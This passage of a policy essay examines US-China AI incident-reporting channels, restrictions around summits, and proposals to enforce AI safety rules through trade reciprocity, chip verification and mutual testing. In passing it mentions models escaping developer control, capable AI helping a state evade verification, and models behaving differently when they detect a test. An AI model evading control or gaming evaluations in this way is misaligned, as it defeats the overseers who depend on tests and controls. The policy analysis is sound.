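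Yuyuan Tantian reported that a person involved in the Chinese negotiations said time had been very short, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. According to the post, they would first need to agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control over a model. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report. The post warned that without reports, nobody would build up a record of cases that could show how the risks develop.

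The two sides may define an incident differently. Bessent's proposal covered threats to national security. Yuyuan Tantian's main concern was a model that escapes its developer's control, but it also mentioned deepfakes that damage public trust. A definition that includes deepfakes could lead to constant complaints about fake videos through the channel. If the definition covers only national security threats, a government could decide that a dangerous accident in one of its own laboratories did not threaten the other country and choose not to report it.

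Berkowitz reported that some commentators likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone." The Soviet-American hotline of 1963 also came without a duty to use it. In 1971 the two countries agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The September texts resemble the 1963 arrangement more than the 1971 one.

A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries had had a defence hotline for fifteen years.

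*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported on 11 November that Bessent had said the two countries were still setting up a direct line on AI for prompt warnings of serious incidents. Neither government is known to have used it since.

### The November round

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Neither government is known to have announced a session, named a delegation or published a result by early December. Officials could have met privately, but MOFCOM, which had publicised the first AI dialogue, did report another meeting that month. It said on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had met by video six days earlier (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

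Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, during a meeting of about an hour at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that they had agreed on the need for "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation meant to control AI.

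Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported only Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It did not mention the guardrails, the dialogue or the channel. Since Trump did not say what the guardrails were and Beijing did not confirm the agreement, "minimum guardrails" is best understood as a shared sentiment.

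The White House could count this conversation as the exchange it had promised "by November". It would hardly meet the terms of the Chinese text, which appears to refer to a separate session. The conversation lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time to define an AI incident.

George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, suggested to Ng that both sides preferred subjects where they could show results. Farm trade was easier than AI or chip controls. Chen's explanation fits what happened, but so does Trump's reluctance to accept rules, which he had expressed before the September agreement.

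### Restrictions around each meeting

Nearly every meeting came within weeks of a new restriction or accusation.

| Meeting | Nearby measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | US announces higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors | Same day |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | US tightens chip controls, 2 December; China bans mineral sales to the US, 3 December | 16 and 17 days after |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Chinese customs blocks an Nvidia gaming card | Last day of the summit |
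| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation, 8 September | 15 days before |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | US requires licences for renting advanced chips to Chinese customers, 16 November | Three days before |

In October, between the Washington and Shenzhen meetings, MOFCOM protested against the DeepSeek ban and urged the United States to use the new dialogue. It treated the dialogue as a place to complain about restrictions, as the Chinese delegation had done in Geneva. No American official is known to have accepted that use, and Bessent described the dialogue's purpose as managing risks and avoiding misunderstandings.

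Beijing also kept talking after the November chip rule, although it threatened countermeasures the next day. In September it had agreed to extend the trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, delaying the return of mineral controls due in early November. According to BigGo Finance, the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce. By then China had not reimposed the mineral controls, its strongest penalty, though it could still do so in January.

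### Separate tracks, or each restriction weakening the talks

One interpretation is that talks and restrictions proceed independently, because rivals can compete over chips and still need to warn each other of an accident. Bessent came close to this view in November, when he said the two countries should show how to combine competition with responsible leadership. The former officials Chow quoted also defended the talks as useful to American security, a benefit that does not depend on friendly relations.

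*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan CGAIG, a research centre in Shanghai, similarly described the two leaders as dealing with AI more pragmatically even as their technological competition intensified. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September focus on working-level contact and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

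Chinese state media more often argue that restrictions undermine cooperation. An October 2026 commentary on the state-run site China Economic Net argued that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation and leave the two countries less room to work together. Outside China, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip rule, among other strains, would test the wider improvement in relations.

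The dates favour the separate-tracks reading, at least for whether meetings happen. No restriction in the table stopped a summit. China suspended consultations on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan, so it could have done the same over chips or DeepSeek but chose not to. On 16 November 2026, China's foreign ministry criticised "closed and exclusive" circles after the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries. In the same answer, it confirmed that preparations for the Shenzhen summit were continuing, according to China News Service.

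But neither side has yet had to give anything up in these meetings. Restrictions are more likely to affect what officials are willing to disclose. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and Beijing reported it, American officials would have new evidence for banning Chinese models from private companies as well as from civilian agencies. An American report of a similar accident could give Chinese regulators another reason to keep Claude and ChatGPT out. Each government would have to trust the other not to use a warning this way, and neither September text contains such a promise.

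On the last day of the September summit, Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). They argued that regular contact would let officials learn, before an accident, whom to call and whether to believe them. Three leaders' meetings in a year may have helped Trump and Xi in that way, but the officials who would have to handle an AI accident have held only one known dialogue, which was part of a trade negotiation.

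## Whether reciprocity could enforce AI safety rules

The texts that Washington and Beijing published in September 2026 contain no penalty for a government that hides an AI accident. Some researchers propose using trade as a penalty. Governments would agree on a safety rule and open their markets to one another's AI, or sell one another chips, as long as each followed it. The rule might require outsiders to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. A country that broke the rule would lose part of its access, roughly in proportion to the breach, and regain it by complying again.

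The best argument for using reciprocity to enforce AI safety rules is that fear of foreign rivals often stops governments from adopting such rules at home. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), lobbyists appear to have turned Congress against regulation by arguing that strict rules would help China, while Beijing retreated from its own stricter proposals amid talk that falling behind was the greater danger. A shared rule that cut off a rival's access if it cheated would address both worries. Governments also have the powers to enforce such a rule. They have blocked chatbots, refused chips and shut off models within days, without an international court. They have seldom told the other side what would end a restriction, but a shared rule would make this clear to everyone.

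### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) worked out the idea in most detail. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries, rather than companies, that had adopted minimum standards and had a regulator able to enforce them. One suggested standard would require a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in China's draft export catalogue.

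Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A chatbot maker in an uncertified country could not sell in any member country, and neither could a carmaker that built the chatbot into its dashboards.

Civil aviation already has a similar system of conditional access. National regulators license their own airlines and crews under standards set by a United Nations agency. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet those standards and can bar airlines from countries whose regulators fall short. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the same standards. The United States and China, though rivals, have therefore both accepted conditional access in an industry where accidents kill people.

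Trager and colleagues add the option of making the trade ban a condition of certification. Punishing a violator usually takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to another. If every member has already written the ban into its own law, the penalty applies by default, and it takes political effort to stop it. Trager and colleagues concede that such an agreement would be harder to start and that the departure of one large market could unravel it. Their approach also doesn't cover military AI.

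Supporters of using reciprocity to enforce AI safety rules draw some confidence from a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. That may be partly because governments more readily accept penalties for rules they already mean to keep.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a smaller club, a coalition of democracies that would shut uncertified AI services out of its markets. It argues that chip controls work only temporarily, because developers need less computing each year for the same result, whereas sellers will always want rich customers. The club would be easier to form than a worldwide organisation. It would not change relations between the United States and China, where most of the retaliation has happened.

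### Accepting each other's tests

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would include both countries. Public AI safety institutes would audit every model above a computing threshold during training. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, its government would have to ensure that work on the model paused.

Enforcing AI safety rules through reciprocity would require countries to recognize each other's test results. The most revealing tests need access to a model's parameters and staff with security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. American officials would have to accept Chinese results for Chinese models, and Chinese officials would have to accept American results for American models. The British and American institutes have tested models together, including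 OpenAI's o1, but their countries are allies. In early 2025 China had no single official institute, although researchers had identified five bodies that together did similar work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores governments on their AI rules, and its criteria include international recognition of certification and joint investigations.

Test results are also weaker evidence than a trade penalty needs. The UK institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous biology knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that does well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Two honest institutes could therefore disagree about the same model. A rule would be easier to enforce if it covered conduct that an auditor can check, such as whether a developer submitted its model for testing, secured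 its parameters and reported accidents. Scholefield and colleagues recommend audits of security and management practices alongside model tests.

### Checking the chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of verification for large-scale AI, and most proposals start with the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines an approach in which an agreement sets a computing threshold above which a violation becomes possible, and inspectors account for all computing above it. The paper assesses only whether the techniques could work, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips, because inspectors would struggle to find a secret data centre.

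Knowing where the chips are is not enough to tell what they are being used for. Nuclear inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium on a wall, but according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), an inspector in an AI data centre would find nothing physical that distinguished a permitted computation from a forbidden one. The paper discusses building checks into the chips, which could block computations that the agreement forbids.

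*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lets a country keep running its own chips only as long as supervisors can verify that it is not using them for forbidden work. If they cannot, the country must switch the chips off while inspectors watch, and an international council could disable chips remotely.

Beijing already suspects that Nvidia's H20 chips have back doors, so it would find remote deactivation very hard to accept. Washington would be no more willing to accept a switch designed by Chinese engineers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, therefore considers how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. It groups the methods by whether they rely on oversight, proofs or infrastructure, and finds that they vary in maturity.

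### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

In Axelrod's repeated game, each player can see the other's last move, though sometimes inaccurately. A government that breaks an AI safety rule will try to hide it, so reciprocity can deter cheating only if discovery is likely enough to make cheating not worth the risk.

Suppose two governments each promise to limit how their laboratories train AI. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets 3 points a round while both comply, and a government that secretly breaks its promise gets 5. If the other side finds out, it ends cooperation for good, and both get 1 point a round from then on. Let *q* be the chance of discovery in any round and *d* the weight of the next round, which Axelrod called *w*.

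A breach gains 2 points now. If the other side discovers it, the cheat loses 2 points in every later round, which adds up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good when

*q* × 2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which gives *q* ≥ 2(1 − *d*)/(2*d*).

With *d* at 0.9, *q* must be at least 0.11. With *d* at 0.7, it must be at least 0.43.

The first figure is encouraging because it means inspectors need not be very good. If a round lasts a year, a government that cares about the long run will comply even if a breach is more likely than not to stay hidden for five years. But a government that expects AI to settle its rivalry soon would comply only if it faced roughly a 43 per cent chance of discovery each year.

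The implications for AI depend on the rule. A large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that chip records, power data and satellite images might well reveal it. A laboratory's internal use of an unreleased model is much harder to observe, because the model can run on the same machines that serve ordinary customers. Even the 11 per cent may be unachievable there without inspectors or monitoring devices inside the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that highly capable AI could help a cheat evade the checks.

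The calculation is for a permanent penalty, but the proposed penalty is reversible. If both sides return to cooperation after a fixed number of rounds, a country that cheats has less to lose, so inspectors have to catch more of the breaches to deter cheating.

| Length of the penalty | Detection needed, *d* = 0.9 | Detection needed, *d* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | Even certain detection is too weak | Even certain detection is too weak |
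| 2 rounds | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 5 rounds | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 10 rounds | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Permanent | 0.11 | 0.43 |

A country that regained its access as soon as it stopped cheating would lose access for only about one round, so it would have little reason not to cheat. To deter cheating, the penalty has to last longer than the breach. Under the international law of countermeasures, a penalty must end when the breach does, so governments would have to write the longer penalty into the agreement.

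But false alarms make permanent penalties riskier. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant country in one round out of twenty, perhaps because a shipment of chips went missing or a data centre's power use jumped for an innocent reason. With permanent penalties, the agreement has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty rounds. Cheating also becomes more tempting, since an honest government may lose its access anyway. At *d* = 0.9, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 0.11 to 0.21. Shorter penalties do less damage after a mistake but require better detection.

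Mistaken retaliation would be less likely if governments checked accusations before acting on them. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections when one member suspects another of a violation, a precedent that Scholefield and colleagues mention. An accused government could use a similar inspection to clear itself, provided it was willing to let foreigners into its best AI laboratories.

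### Penalties under WTO rules

World trade law has long made retaliation part of its rules. Under the WTO's dispute procedure, a panel must find that a member has broken the rules before another member may retaliate. The losing member then gets a reasonable time to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If it does not comply and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner may ask permission to withdraw trade concessions of its own.

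The penalty must be "equivalent" to the harm, and an arbitrator settles any dispute about the amount. The winner must lift the penalty once the offending measure is gone. With an appeal, it can take nearly two and a half years to get from the appointment of the panel to the first penalty.

WTO members rarely reach the stage of authorised retaliation. Vidigal (2017) counted 169 requests for consultations between 2007 and 2016, which led to 64 adopted rulings and only five authorisations to retaliate. Most disputes evidently ended earlier because the losing side complied, the parties settled or the winner saw no point in continuing.

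Small countries may be least able to enforce AI safety rules through retaliation. Bown and Pauwelyn (2010) report the criticism that WTO enforcement measures are "virtually meaningless" when a small market faces a large one. Antigua and Barbuda, for example, won a WTO case in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling, a digital service supplied from abroad, as many chatbots are. Arbitrators let it retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States kept the restrictions. Large economies also have less to fear from retaliation. According to an analysis on VoxEU, the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada tended to resist rulings, which forced the winners to request retaliation.

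The WTO's experience supports part of the proposal. A neutral judge and a limit on the penalty kept many trade disputes from turning into endless reprisals. But the system deals with breaches that exporters notice at once, because their goods stop selling. A penalty equal to the harm is a poor deterrent to hidden breaches. If a government expects inspectors to catch it one time in nine, the penalty has to be about nine times the gain to deter it. Two years is also far too long to wait for a panel's report on AI, because a laboratory may release several new models in that time. As long as the appeals body cannot hear cases, a losing government can block the result by appealing.

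### What happened to New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. To check compliance, the two countries exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when missiles moved and inspected each other's bases. They agreed to suspend inspections during the pandemic in 2020, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume.

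In February 2023 Russia formally suspended its part in the verification system. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Vladimir Putin said it would return only if Washington stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. He later said Russia would still keep to the limits.

The American response to Russia's violations of the New START treaty is the closest real example of the penalty that AI proposals envisage. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes four steps. In March 2023, the United States withheld its own data after confirming that Russia would not send any. In June it stopped most notifications, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and withheld flight data from missile tests. It called these steps "proportionate, reversible", told Russia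 about them beforehand and offered to reverse them if Russia complied. It kept to the warhead limit and continued to announce its missile launches under an older agreement.

Russia did not change its position. In June 2023 an American official said Moscow had "refused to change their current course on New START" (Arms Control Today, *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*). By January 2025 the U.S. State Department (2025) could no longer determine whether Russia had stayed within the treaty's limit during the previous year. It thought Russia had probably been close to the limit and might have gone slightly over it at times, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

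In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the New START limits for one more year, without verification. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump wanted a new and better treaty, and Russia said it would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. In Shenzhen in November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but this is far short of a treaty.

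The American penalties met the fairness standards in AI proposals, but they failed because they took away something Russia had already decided to do without. Russia wanted concessions over Ukraine, and losing American data gave it no reason to drop that demand. Withholding data in return also left each side knowing less. An AI agreement should therefore punish a refused inspection with trade restrictions and require the punishing state to keep its own data centres open to inspectors.

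The warhead limits roughly held without inspections, which suggests that rivals can restrain themselves for a while when neither gains much from exceeding them. A government that expects a decisive advantage from more capable AI might not be as restrained.

### Security bans that offer nothing

Governments that banned DeepSeek on official devices mostly set no condition for its return, and many would say that none is possible. If the worry is that Beijing could force a Chinese company to hand over data, no safety test will remove that worry. Critics of conditional access can fairly say that a security ban is a decision to do without the product and includes no offer to the other side.

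However, many of the dangers that safety rules address, such as a model helping an amateur make a weapon or escaping its developer's control, do not depend on who built the model. Governments can set conditions to address these dangers, as Italy and South Korea did for data protection when they suspended ChatGPT and DeepSeek, respectively, and later let them back. They could keep excluding foreign chatbots from their ministries while admitting tested ones to the consumer market. The proposal cannot resolve distrust of the supplier's government.

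### Deadlock and penalties already spent

A harder problem is deadlock, since both sides may prefer mutual restriction. A country that is building its own chips and models loses less when cooperation ends. If a country caught cheating then gets 2 points a round instead of 1, the chance of detection needed to deter it doubles, to 0.22 at *d* = 0.9 and 0.86 at *d* = 0.7. If it gets 3 points, as much as it got from cooperating, no level of detection will deter it. China's switch from Nvidia to Huawei chips reduces its loss from ending cooperation.

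The United States and China also have many of their possible penalties in place already. The United States withholds its best chips from China, and ChatGPT has never been available there. Each government would first have to grant new access that it could later withdraw, or promise to lift an existing restriction as a reward for compliance. Few politicians in either country would want to defend either step.

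Supporters can reply that governments deadlocked over market access could still agree on safety. A government may be happy to keep foreign chatbots out and still prefer that neither country trains a model it cannot control. Each side could enforce such an agreement by threatening any sector in which the other still has something to lose, such as China's access to rented chips or the United States' supply of rare earths. The 2025 truce showed that such threats can move both governments, though it dealt with tariffs and subsidiaries rather than AI safety.

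Enforcing AI safety rules through reciprocity would require the United States and China to agree that they face a common danger. So far, each tends to see the other as the danger, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings Institution panel in October 2026 that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI. He cited different perceptions of risk and a lack of data, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

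Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested starting with technical exchanges that need no binding reciprocal restraints. For example, officials could compare ways to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. This order seems right because governments cannot set a fair penalty for breaking a rule until they agree on how to tell whether anyone has broken it.

### Safety as a pretext

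Any government that can exclude foreign AI on safety grounds can also use that power to block cheaper competitors. The same problem has come up in trade law. The EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones on health grounds, and WTO judges ruled in 1998 that it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The United States imposed duties on about $117 million of European goods a year, but the EU kept the ban. The two sides settled in 2009 with a larger import quota for hormone-free American beef. Each side thought the other was being protectionist, and European consumers did dislike the hormones.

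A published standard that also binds domestic developers would make abuse harder, as would letting another country's institute repeat the test. Under Trager and colleagues' design, an international body would judge a country's regulator, so no government could single out a competitor's product by itself. Officials could still choose tests that their own companies happened to pass, and the science of testing is not yet developed enough for an outsider to prove bad faith.

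### Companies and third countries

A rule between two governments covers only those two, so a laboratory could train its model in a country that had not signed, or publish the parameters so that anyone could run them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* acknowledges that published models already carry considerable potential for harm that export controls cannot reach. Malaysia, for example, lacks proper records of who is buying advanced chips.

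Trager and colleagues would use trade to bring in countries with lax AI rules, since losing the American, European and Chinese markets together would cost Malaysia far more than it earns from lax rules. This works only if the big markets act together, because a country shut out by one bloc can turn to the other. The more AI divides into blocs, the less an exclusion costs. Conditional market access cannot undo the publication of a model, so a rule would have to require testing before release.

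### The June 2026 order as a test

The American order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the closest a government has come to withdrawing access to a leading model over a safety failure. It passes the tests of speed and reversibility because it came within days of the reported failure and lasted only eighteen days.

It fails most of the other requirements. No published standard specified how well a model's safeguards must work, so Anthropic could not have known beforehand that it was in breach, and it learned what would restore access only in private talks. Officials did not turn those terms into a rule for other developers, although Anthropic's tests suggested that rival models could find the same software flaws.

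The order also penalized the wrong people. Residents of Britain and Canada lost access to the models, though their governments had broken no agreement and could do nothing to restore that access. Because no foreign state had provoked the order, it was domestic safety regulation carried out through an export law, and other governments had nothing to reciprocate.

Washington could instead have used the same power to require any model with strong hacking abilities to block a stated share of attempts to bypass its safeguards, in tests run by a public institute. The rule would have applied to every developer selling in the United States, and Washington would have readmitted any model that passed. Washington could also have accepted results from the British institute, and Britain could have adopted the same rule and excluded an American model that failed it.

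China would have been the difficult case. Anthropic can add a filter on its own servers, but anyone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model can remove its filters. A neutral test of safeguards would therefore have excluded the most capable open models, most of them Chinese, and Beijing would probably have treated the rule as a ban on Chinese AI.
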